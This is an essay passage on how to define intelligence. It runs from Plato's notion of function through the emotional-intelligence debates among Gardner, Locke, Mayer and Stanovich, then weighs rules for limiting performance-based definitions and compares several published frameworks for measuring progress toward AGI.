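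In Book I of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that a thing's function is what only it can do, or what it does better than anything else. A dagger can trim vines, but a pruning knife does it best, so trimming vines is the pruning knife's function. Anything with a function also has an excellence, or virtue (the Greek *aretē* covers both), which enables it to perform that function well. The excellence of eyes is sight. The soul's function is to deliberate, to rule and to live. Socrates' opponent has already agreed that the soul's excellence is justice, so Socrates concludes that the just person lives well.

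If "intelligence" replaces Plato's "excellence", the result looks very like the functional definition. "She is emotionally intelligent" would mean "she is good with emotions". The psychologist Keith Stanovich complains that modern theories use the word this way. In *Assessing Cognitive Abilities* (2014), he translates Sternberg's high practical intelligence as "optimal behavior in the domain of practical affairs", and takes Gardner's bodily-kinesthetic intelligence to mean little more than functioning well with one's body. He thinks the word "intelligence" adds nothing to either phrase except status.

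Plato supplies a reply in Book IV of the *Republic*, where he asks what makes a city wise. Its carpenters' knowledge makes it good only at carpentry. The city is wise because a few of its people know how to deliberate about the affairs of the whole city. Wisdom is thus one excellence among others, distinguished by its function. A defender of the functional definition can likewise say that intelligence is excellence at certain functions, though the critic may then fairly ask which functions those are.

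Calling someone "intelligent" rather than "good at" something probably adds a prediction about their other skills. Someone told that a nurse is emotionally intelligent, and not just good at calming frightened men, will also expect her to manage an angry child. A thermostat's skill supports no such expectations. The word is useful to the extent that the expectations come true, which depends on how closely the skills in the domain are related. Test scores suggest that emotional skills correlate moderately well and social skills rather poorly.

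Plato's argument also moves from doing well to being morally good, and people who praise emotional intelligence often make the same move. In *Using Our Intelligences for Good, Not Bad*, however, Gardner calls his intelligences amoral and points out that Goethe and Goebbels were both masters of the German language. Gardner thinks Goleman mixes description with prescription.

### Talents or intelligences

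Gardner's critics have often told him to call his intelligences "talents". He has replied that he would gladly do so if they also called skill with language and logic talents. He objects to calling those two skills intelligence and others, such as dance, mere talents. In a passage reproduced in New Learning Online's *Gardner's Multiple Intelligences*, he complains that society has put language and logic "on a pedestal" and says that all seven of the intelligences he then recognised have an equal claim to priority.

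This reply answers people who object only that dancing doesn't deserve such a prestigious word. It is weaker against people who reserve "intelligence" for general abilities. Tests of language and reasoning predict how people do on many other tests, whereas Visser found no significant link between general ability and scores on her musical and bodily tests. That is a reason other than prestige to treat language and logic differently. Gardner has admitted that a book called *Seven Talents* would not have received the attention that *Frames of Mind* did, which somewhat supports Stanovich's point about status.

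Gardner doesn't count every ability as an intelligence. Harvard Gazette's *Multiple interests* (2010) reports his joke that he doesn't wake up with the idea of "a sexual intelligence or a cooking intelligence". Anyone may nominate a new intelligence, but he asks them to start with a set of criteria for what counts as one. In Edutopia's *An Interview with the Father of Multiple Intelligences*, he says he added only one intelligence, the naturalistic, in 25 years.

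His restraint comes from his criteria, however. Someone who looks only at performance has given up most of those criteria and can't count on the same restraint.

### Locke's case against emotional intelligence

In 2005 the *Journal of Organizational Behavior* published three attacks on emotional intelligence and two replies. The most radical attack was *Why emotional intelligence is an invalid concept*, by Edwin Locke, a psychologist known for research on how goals motivate workers. Locke (2005) argues that emotional intelligence is not a form of intelligence, and that it is defined so broadly that it has no intelligible meaning.

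According to Sfetcu's summary, Locke defines intelligence as the ability to understand abstractions, a single ability that people can apply to anything. A man who works out that he is snapping at his wife because he envies her promotion uses the same ability he would use to understand a chemistry textbook. On this view, applying intelligence to emotions does not create a second intelligence. Locke also thinks that Mayer's phrase "to reason with emotion" is a contradiction in terms, and he prefers to speak of skill at introspection. He looked at the long lists of leadership qualities that writers had gathered under the name "emotional intelligence" and asked what the concept did *not* include.

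The two charges can't both be true of the same concept, because a term with no intelligible meaning can't be identified as ordinary intelligence applied to emotions. They make sense as objections to different theories. *Rumors of the Death of Emotional Intelligence in Organizational Behavior*, by Ashkanasy and Daus, makes roughly this reply in the same issue. It separates the ability tests of Mayer's team, questionnaires based on the same definition, and broader models such as Bar-On's and Goleman's. It agrees with much of Locke's criticism of the broader models, and tells consultants to go on using them "but please do not confuse them with emotional intelligence".

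Mayer, Salovey and Caruso (2008), in *Emotional Intelligence: New Ability or Eclectic Traits?*, agree that people use the term for too many things, and admit that their own first model was too broad because it included flexible planning and creative thinking. But they mostly blame mixed models, which added qualities such as zeal, assertiveness and self-regard. They collected correlations between several measures and a standard personality questionnaire, and the difference is clearest on two of the questionnaire's five traits.

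| Measure | Neuroticism | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| MSCEIT (ability test) | −.08 | .11 |
| Bar-On's questionnaire (mixed model) | −.57 | .37 |
| Trait Emotional Intelligence Questionnaire (mixed model) | −.70 | .65 |
| Another questionnaire for the same personality traits | .66 | .76 |

The minus signs mean that people with higher scores were less neurotic. The trait questionnaire correlates with neuroticism about as strongly as a second neuroticism scale does. Locke was therefore right that some people were using "emotional intelligence" as a new name for something else, and Mayer, Salovey and Caruso recommend reserving the term for abilities.

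The remaining claim, that skill with emotions is just general intelligence applied to emotions, is an empirical one. MacCann's 2014 study suggests that Locke was more right than wrong about the overlap, since g explained most, but not all, of the differences in emotional intelligence.

Locke's own definition may be too narrow. According to *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, the definition with the widest support among experts since the mid-1990s includes planning, solving problems and learning from experience as well as thinking abstractly. Intelligence tests also commonly ask people to rotate shapes in their minds, which is not obviously a matter of understanding abstractions. The objection that a broader definition dilutes the concept also assumes that the concept was once clear, which Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, doubted. In *Phlogiston, Animal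 Magnetism, and Intelligence*, Jensen (1994) grouped the word "intelligence" with two discarded eighteenth-century ideas, animal magnetism and phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off. He judged all three scientifically unsatisfactory.

### Reasoning with emotion, and the question of motives

Ashkanasy and Daus answer the charge of contradiction by citing a patient whom Antonio Damasio described in 1994. The patient still had a high IQ after damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion, and he could drive calmly over icy roads while other drivers skidded. When Damasio offered him two dates for his next appointment, the patient spent nearly half an hour going through the reasons for and against each and could not choose. Ashkanasy and Daus conclude that people do reason with emotion.

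The case shows that someone without normal feelings can be hopeless at simple decisions. It is less clear that feeling is part of reasoning. Feeling might instead be what stops us reasoning at a sensible moment, and Locke could accept that. The case also gives little support to the idea that emotional intelligence is an ability, because having emotions is different from being skilled at understanding them.

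Locke also suspected that broad definitions appeal to egalitarians, who would like everyone to be equal in intelligence in some form. Ashkanasy and Daus rejected this and said that, as academics, they favoured rigorous intellectual standards for college admission. Even if Locke were right about the motive, it would prove little, since people can have political reasons for liking a true theory.

The objection has some basis. Stanovich observes that teachers use Gardner's theory to motivate pupils by showing them that "everyone is intelligent in some way". Whether that is true depends on how many intelligences there are and how high the bar is set. Suppose that there are eight independent intelligences, and that being intelligent in a domain means being in its top tenth. The chance that a person reaches the top tenth in at least one is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 per cent, so 43 per cent of people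 would excel at nothing on the list. Since most of the abilities correlate positively, the same people tend to do well in several domains, and the real share who excel at nothing would be higher. Even with independent abilities, it would take 29 of them before 95 per cent of people excelled at something. For nearly everyone to be intelligent in some way, there would have to be a long list of narrow intelligences, which the critics fear and Gardner refuses to draw up.

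### Clever people who act foolishly

Stanovich's main objection concerns rational thinking. Most people know someone clever who makes terrible decisions. In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, he calls this "dysrationalia", the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. But if "intelligence" includes acting well in general, it is a contradiction to say that a highly intelligent person habitually acts foolishly, and a definition that makes a common and true observation contradictory is flawed. Stanovich points out in Big Think's *Why do seemingly intelligent people make some of the stupidest decisions?* that dictionary definitions, taken literally, already have this effect.

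He also thinks that the broad definition hides what IQ tests leave out. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, give an example. One person in 1,000 has a certain virus, and a test detects every case but also gives a false positive for 5 per cent of people without it. When asked how likely a randomly chosen person who tests positive is to have the virus, people most often answer 95 per cent. The correct answer is about 2 per cent, or 1 in 51, because about 50 uninfected people test positive for each infected person who does.

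IQ tests contain no such questions. Stanovich and West report that scores on tasks of this kind correlate between .20 and .35 with intelligence, so the two share 4 to 12 per cent of their variance. Among university students, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it favours one's own side is almost unrelated to intelligence. Stanovich and West add that critics who fault IQ tests for ignoring empathy and social skill reinforce the mistaken idea that the tests cover everything to do with thinking.

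The charge of contradiction applies only to a definition that treats all good conduct as one quality. A functional definition that names its domains can describe a clever fool without contradiction. A physicist who is excellent at physics and dreadful with money gets two scores, because these are two functions. Even within one domain, a person who usually does well can sometimes do badly, as a good tennis player sometimes hits the net. "Intellectual intelligence" and "financial intelligence" may be ugly phrases, but they let us describe the physicist exactly.

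Jonathan Baron, another psychologist who studies decisions, doesn't accept the separation of intelligence from rational thinking. His *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems* (2018) defines intelligence as a set of general traits that help people achieve their rational goals, whatever these are, and sees no reason to exclude dispositions such as open-mindedness and perseverance. On this definition, rational thinking is part of intelligence. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* instead treats intelligence as one component of rationality. Both sides recognise the same mental capacities and habits of thought, and both hold that the habits matter, so they disagree about few facts.

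A stronger objection to Stanovich comes from his own test of rational thinking, which he published with West and Maggie Toplak in 2016. Scores on the full test correlated about .7 with general mental ability (g), far above the .20 to .35 for single tasks. Part of the reason must be that a long battery is more reliable than one short task. A correlation of .7 still leaves half the variance unshared, so some people score high on general ability and low on rational thinking. But it is hardly lower than the correlations between accepted broad abilities and g, and it fits poorly with Stanovich's insistence that intelligence and rationality are "very different".

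His worry about attention is harder to dismiss. He argues that people value what gets measured, and that nobody will bother to measure rationality if they assume "intelligence" already includes it. He also predicts that broadening the word will backfire on those who do it to make IQ seem less important. Since everyone associates "intelligence" with IQ, he reasons, raising the word's standing will raise IQ's standing too. This is plausible, though he offers no measurements of esteem to support it.

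### One word for unlike things

Stanovich thinks broad theorists break a rule he sets out, that things with the same name should go together. When such things don't go together, people who hear the name will draw false inferences through equivocation, the fallacy in which a word changes its meaning partway through an argument. A hospital manager might reason that intelligent assistants can safely work unsupervised, that a certain language model is emotionally intelligent, and that it can therefore safely work unsupervised. The conclusion follows only if "intelligent" means the same thing in both premises, which it doesn't.

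Such mistakes have already happened with emotional intelligence. Goleman wrote in 1998 that it accounted for "nearly 90%" of the difference between star performers at work and average ones, and in 2000 an article in a refereed journal attributed over 85 per cent of outstanding performance among top leaders to it. Both figures, which Mayer, Salovey and Caruso trace, concern the broad mixture of qualities that Goleman had popularised. When a researcher gave the MSCEIT to 122 managers in public service, their scores correlated .26 with supervisors' ratings of business results, which is about 7 per cent of the variance. A company that buys the MSCEIT because of the earlier figures has confused two different things that are both called emotional intelligence.

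Austin and Saklofske (2005), in *Far Too Many Intelligences?*, point out that calling both a self-rating questionnaire and a performance test measures of "emotional intelligence" prejudges whether they measure the same thing. They think that calling emotional, social or practical skill an intelligence may be premature. Even performance tests of the same narrow ability can correlate weakly. Mayer, Salovey and Caruso report that the MSCEIT and other performance tests of perceiving emotions mostly correlated between .00 and .30 with one another, and they say that researchers need to understand this better.

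One reply is that many words cover unlike things without misleading anyone. Elephants and computers both have memories, but nobody infers that a computer remembers the way an elephant does. The adjective in "emotional intelligence" should likewise warn readers not to assume that it resembles other intelligence. But a wild duck is a duck and a rubber duck isn't, and the grammar doesn't show whether emotional intelligence is a kind of intelligence.

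The risk of wrongly inferring one ability from another is greatest when the two are related closely enough to make the inference tempting but not closely enough to make it safe. Emotional and verbal ability are an example, with a correlation of about .35. If scores follow a bell curve, most people at the 98th percentile for verbal ability are also above average in emotional ability, but more than a fifth are below average. An employer who hires one of these people because they are described as "intelligent" takes that risk without knowing it.

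Despite this objection, people can still use the word "intelligence" across domains if they check each inference from one domain to another.

### A word that describes and praises

Stanovich's remark about status applies to the old use of the word as much as to the new ones. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues attribute disputes over the definition of intelligence to people using the word to evaluate as well as describe. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson explained in 1938 how people exploit such words. He imagined a community that calls people "cultured" if they are well read and know the arts. Someone then announces that the true meaning of culture is imaginative sensitivity. The speaker wants the community to transfer its admiration from the well read to the sensitive, and is not reporting how people use the word. Stevenson called this a persuasive definition.

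Gardner's choice of "intelligences" over "talents" fits Stevenson's description of a persuasive definition well, as does Goleman's subtitle, *Why it can matter more than IQ*. But Locke's definition is persuasive in the same sense, because counting only a grasp of abstractions as real intelligence reserves the word's prestige for the ability that already had it. Critics who think the concept has become too broad tend to notice the persuasion in new definitions and overlook it in the one they grew up with. Redefining intelligence is also more sensitive than abandoning a purely scientific concept such as phlogiston, because schools use intelligence to judge children.

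Definitions of human-level AI involve the same kind of choice. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite OpenAI's charter, which defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That standard excludes unpaid care of a sick parent. Google DeepMind's framework rejects the economic standard as too narrow but leaves out physical tasks without explaining why. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a robot could walk into a stranger's house and make coffee, but a robot that passed would get no credit for it under DeepMind's framework. Each organisation has decided which abilities are worth ranking, and neither has made a factual mistake in doing so.

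Only part of the dispute over breadth is about values. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested in 2011 that people who suspect a dispute is merely verbal should ban the disputed word and see whether they still disagree. Without the word "intelligence", Locke and Mayer would still disagree about whether skill with emotions is anything more than general ability plus experience, and studies can settle that. Baron and Stanovich would have little left to argue about. Gardner and his critics would have two disagreements. One is whether musical, bodily and other abilities vary independently of reasoning, a question on which there are test scores. The other is how many hours a school should give to dancing and to algebra, a question of values that parents and teachers would have to argue about even if psychologists had never used the word "intelligence".

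## Ways to limit the definition, tried on the same cases

A definition that accepts any function makes a brick intelligent at staying put. People who want to keep judging by performance can avoid this by adding a rule about which functions count. The main candidates are:

- The information rule counts only functions of handling information. *AI Evaluation* (2014) takes this line when it defines a cognitive ability as what lets individuals perform well in a range of information-processing tasks.
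- The breadth rule counts only performance that holds up under widely varying conditions or that the system learned quickly.
- The choice rule counts choosing what to do, but not carrying it out.
- The correlation rule counts only abilities that, among people, go with mental abilities psychologists already recognise.
- The list rule counts only functions on a fixed list, such as the ten abilities that Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use to judge how close AI has come to a well-educated adult.
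- The naming rule accepts every function but requires speakers to say which one they mean.

Each entry in the table shows whether a rule lets us call that case intelligent at what it does well. The cases include Block's lookup table, which stores a sensible reply to anything an interrogator might type in an hour. The footballer is slow, but he sees where a pass will go and is there when it arrives. Strangers like the charming fool at once, but he notices little about them and makes bad decisions. The swindler takes widows' savings, and the chatbot beats most people on written emotional tests. The list column uses Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities.

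| Case | Information | Breadth | Choice | Correlation | List | Naming: "intelligent at ..." |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | arithmetic |
| Thermostat | Depends on the wording | No | Barely | No evidence | No | keeping a room at 20 degrees |
| Lookup table | Yes | Broad, but learned nothing | Unclear | Yes | Partly | typed conversation for an hour |
| Sprinter | No | Probably not | No | Probably not | No | running 100 metres |
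| Footballer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Partly | reading the play |
| Charming fool | Unclear | Unclear | No | Probably not | No | being liked |
| Swindler | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Partly | getting money out of widows |
| Chatbot | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Partly | written questions about emotions |

The sprinter fails or probably fails every rule except naming. The swindler passes every rule at least in part, because none concerns what a skill is for. MichaelA accepts a similar result in *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*, adding that making agents with bad values more intelligent can do harm, while making them more benevolent would do good.

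### Information and choice

The information rule separates the calculator from the sprinter fairly cleanly. A rough test is whether someone could deliver the result by telephone. This is possible for the product of two numbers or a chess move, but not for a sprint. The footballer's reading of the game also counts, even if a teammate does the running, because "he's about to pass left" can be said over the telephone.

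Whether the thermostat passes the test depends on how its function is described. If its function is to keep the room warm, it fails, because the result is heat. If its function is to report whether the heating should be on, it passes, because the result is a "yes" or a "no". The rule also divides a nurse's skill with a frightened patient. It counts her words, which she could say by telephone, but not her hand on his arm.

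Some people would limit the definition to "mental" or "intellectual" functions. MichaelA objects that they must then define those words, which is hard to do without mentioning intelligence. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes a way of scoring general AI that covers only what humans call "intellectual" capabilities, so by its own account a system could score 95 per cent and still lack motor control. This limit is reasonable for one test, but it doesn't explain what makes a capability intellectual.

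The choice rule excludes the charming fool, whose charm helps him with whatever he attempts but doesn't help him pick what to attempt. It also excludes the calculator, which follows a fixed procedure. But a thermostat selects between on and off, and nearly always correctly. If we say this isn't real choosing because the thermostat never weighs the options, we are no longer judging it by its performance. The lookup table raises the same question, because its replies are well chosen but the people who wrote the table chose them.

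People can also draw the line between choosing an action and carrying it out in different places. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's current list of the abilities that a general AI would need. It separates deciding which output to produce from producing it well, which it calls execution. Yet its entries under execution include selecting the right words, which is most of the work for a nurse delivering bad news.

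### Breadth and correlation

Chen distrusts definitions that rely on words such as "broad" or "complex", which people can interpret as they like. There are about 8 million billion ways to pair two eight-digit numbers, and a calculator multiplies every pair correctly. That sounds very broad, but we call it narrow because one short procedure covers every pair. So a set of conditions might count as varied only if no short procedure can handle them all, which is close to the idea of generalisation difficulty in Chollet's formula. This makes the breadth rule exact without mentioning intelligence, though, as with Chollet's formula, nobody can always calculate the answer. It also makes the sprinter harder to dismiss, because no short procedure will make a body run, even on a track that never changes.

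The lookup table's replies cover every topic, but it has learned nothing. It counts as intelligent if the definition requires either breadth or quick learning, but not if it requires both. Quick learning is also harder to observe. A scout who watches the footballer for one afternoon can see how well he reads the play but not how long he took to learn.

Knowing that a system is broad doesn't tell us what it can do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that agents with similar scores on Legg and Hutter's measure may have very different strengths. Looking only at the emotional domain reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Whether the chatbot performs broadly depends on whether five written tests count as five conditions or as one.

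The correlation rule applies to an ability, regardless of who or what has it. Arithmetic correlates with other mental abilities in people, so the calculator passes, even though it can do nothing else. The rule gives no result for the thermostat, because nobody has checked whether people who are good at keeping a room at 20 degrees are good at anything else. There is some evidence about footballers. In 2012 Torbjörn Vestberg and colleagues gave Swedish players a test in which they joined dots to make as many different patterns as they could in a short time. Players from the top division did better than players from a lower one, and players with better scores tended to have more goals and assists later. This evidence is indirect, because the test measured how well players drew patterns, not how well they read a game.

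The weak point of the correlation rule is the phrase "already recognise", which presupposes that somebody has accepted a set of abilities as mental on other grounds. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report a similar old criticism, that researchers can validate intelligence tests only by referring to intelligence tests.

The order in which psychologists accept abilities can matter too. Suppose they already recognise vocabulary, tact correlates .5 with vocabulary, and skill at party games correlates .5 with tact. These figures allow any correlation between party games and vocabulary from −.5 to 1. If it is 0, skill at party games fails while vocabulary is the only recognised ability, but passes once tact is accepted. After enough rounds, the rule could admit almost anything. Psychologists could prevent this by requiring every new ability to correlate with the original set, but then the choice of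 that set largely determines what counts as intelligence.

### Lists in definitions of general AI

A fixed list avoids arguments about each function as it comes up, but someone has to write it. Researchers who want to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is as capable as people in every area, have done this in some detail. Google DeepMind's first attempt, the "Levels of AGI" framework that Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out in *Position*, suggested what a test should include without fixing a list. Hendrycks and colleagues based their list on the CHC model of human abilities.

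| | Morris and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical functions | Not required | Left out | Motor control, as part of "generation" |
| Social functions | Suggested for a future test | 2 points of 100 for theory of mind, plus parts of other abilities | One of the ten abilities |
| Emotional functions | Suggested, as "intra-personal" intelligence | Recognising emotions in faces, within the visual tasks | Reasoning about others' emotions, and expressing emotion in speech |
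| Weights | None | 10 points for each of ten abilities | None |
| People for comparison | Adults who have the skill in question | A well-educated adult | Adults with at least an upper secondary education |

Morris and colleagues did not require physical tasks, on the grounds that most earlier definitions had left them out and robots lagged behind other AI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the omission unexplained, which is a little harsh, but the reasons are weak. A skill can be part of general ability even if machines are bad at it.

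Hendrycks and colleagues have a better reason, since they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". But this reason doesn't come from the CHC model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists CHC's 16 broad abilities, which include psychomotor, kinesthetic, tactile and olfactory ones. Kevin McGrew, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, had listed balance and static strength among CHC's narrow abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* also draws its list from CHC, and it keeps sensory and motor abilities. The choice to leave out physical abilities therefore rests on a prior view of what belongs to the mind. Hendrycks and colleagues don't apply that view quite consistently, since they award 1 point for moving a pointer quickly and accurately and 3 for the quality of a system's voice.

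Burnell and colleagues include the control of a body or a robot, unlike Google DeepMind's other framework, although Morris and Shane Legg worked on both. They mention touch and smell but leave them out of the detailed list because it is unclear how much these senses matter for intelligent behaviour. They group movement with writing and speaking as one ability but leave open how to combine scores within an ability, so how much movement will count is also undecided. Under some methods, a system that wrote superbly but couldn't move would still do well.

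The weight given to social skill varies even more. Hendrycks and colleagues give 2 points to theory of mind, which is reasoning about what other people believe, want and feel, the same as they give to calculus. They say their list also covers empathy, as part of the 2 points for common sense, and recognising emotions in faces, as part of the 4 points for visual perception. Even if all these points counted as social skill, they would total only 8 of 100. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, two of OpenAI's earlier models, the total score rose from 27 to 57, with theory of mind contributing 2 points. No task on the list requires a system to calm anyone. One sample question is about ways to get a reluctant child to go to school, but it tests how many ideas the system can produce.

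This small share partly reflects the history of the CHC model. *Integrating Hot and Cool Intelligences* describes the model as focused on "cool" abilities, which deal with impersonal information, rather than "hot" ones, which deal with emotions and personal relations. Carroll classified Guilford's social tests under a single narrow ability, knowledge of behaviour. Factor analysis can find only the abilities that researchers have tested, and for most of the twentieth century they mainly tested cool ones.

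Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable, and that a total can hide a crippling weakness. Their example is a system that scores 90 but can't store new memories. The weights don't affect whether a system counts as AGI, since that takes all 100 points, but they do affect the lower scores that people use to track progress. A system that understood nobody could look close to AGI by those scores.

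Burnell and colleagues plot how a system compares with people on each ability separately, without adding up a total. Social cognition therefore gets as much space as memory or reasoning. It covers reading social cues, theory of mind and social skills, which include cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception. The swindler would do very well here, and his greed wouldn't lower his score, because Burnell and colleagues treat what a system tends to do separately from what it can do. The list covers emotion less fully. It includes reasoning about other people's emotions and expressing emotion in the voice, but it doesn't name managing feelings, whether the system's own or anyone else's.

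They justify the list with research on human cognition, but they only hypothesise that these ten abilities are the key ones. They say researchers still have to show how each relates to real-world performance. Suitable tests were also missing when the list came out. In Google's announcement, also titled *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) named social cognition among the five abilities with the largest evaluation gaps and offered prizes for new tests.

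Two researchers who agreed on the functions could still disagree about a system if they compared it with different people. A chatbot might answer questions about feelings better than 60 per cent of adults with a secondary education but only 30 per cent of experienced counsellors. It would be above the median for Burnell and colleagues' sample but below it for the skilled adults in the 2023 framework. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, calls such choices hidden parameters. He checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against evidence from 2024 and 2025. The evidence supported the claim only under definitions based on task performance, not under those based on psychological tests or efficient learning.

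The lists also rely in places on the idea of intelligence they are supposed to define. Morris and colleagues rank systems by performance, with the top level for those that outperform every human. A calculator does this at arithmetic, yet they put calculator software at the bottom, under "No AI". Something other than performance must disqualify it, but they don't specify what. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a related objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, that the framework treats systems as either narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality instead.

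Burnell and colleagues want to judge a system by what it accomplishes, not how. But they wouldn't normally count automatic pattern matching as reasoning, which would exclude the lookup table because of its method. They also list generating internal thoughts as an ability, though they admit it may be impossible to evaluate. An examiner who sees only answers can't check whether a system reasons in this sense or generates internal thoughts.

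### Naming the function

The naming rule doesn't need a list. The philosopher Carnap had a similar rule for the word "probability", which, as Chen recounts, people were using both for how strongly evidence supports a claim and for how often something happens in the long run. Carnap thought that no broader concept covered both, so anyone who used the word had to make clear which they meant. The same rule would let people call the calculator intelligent at arithmetic and the charming fool intelligent at being liked, without implying that the two have anything in common.

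This works only if the names are specific. "Emotionally intelligent" already names a function, but people still take a chatbot's score on written questions as a sign that it can comfort someone. "Intelligent at choosing the best of four written replies" would prevent the mistake, but most people would soon shorten it. The rule also still counts the brick as intelligent, so it gives no reason to say "intelligent at" instead of "good at".

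A definition can combine naming with a rule that supplies a reason, such as requiring that no short procedure can perform the named function. This excludes the thermostat and the calculator but keeps the footballer and the swindler. It also keeps the lookup table, unless the definition limits how much a system may store.
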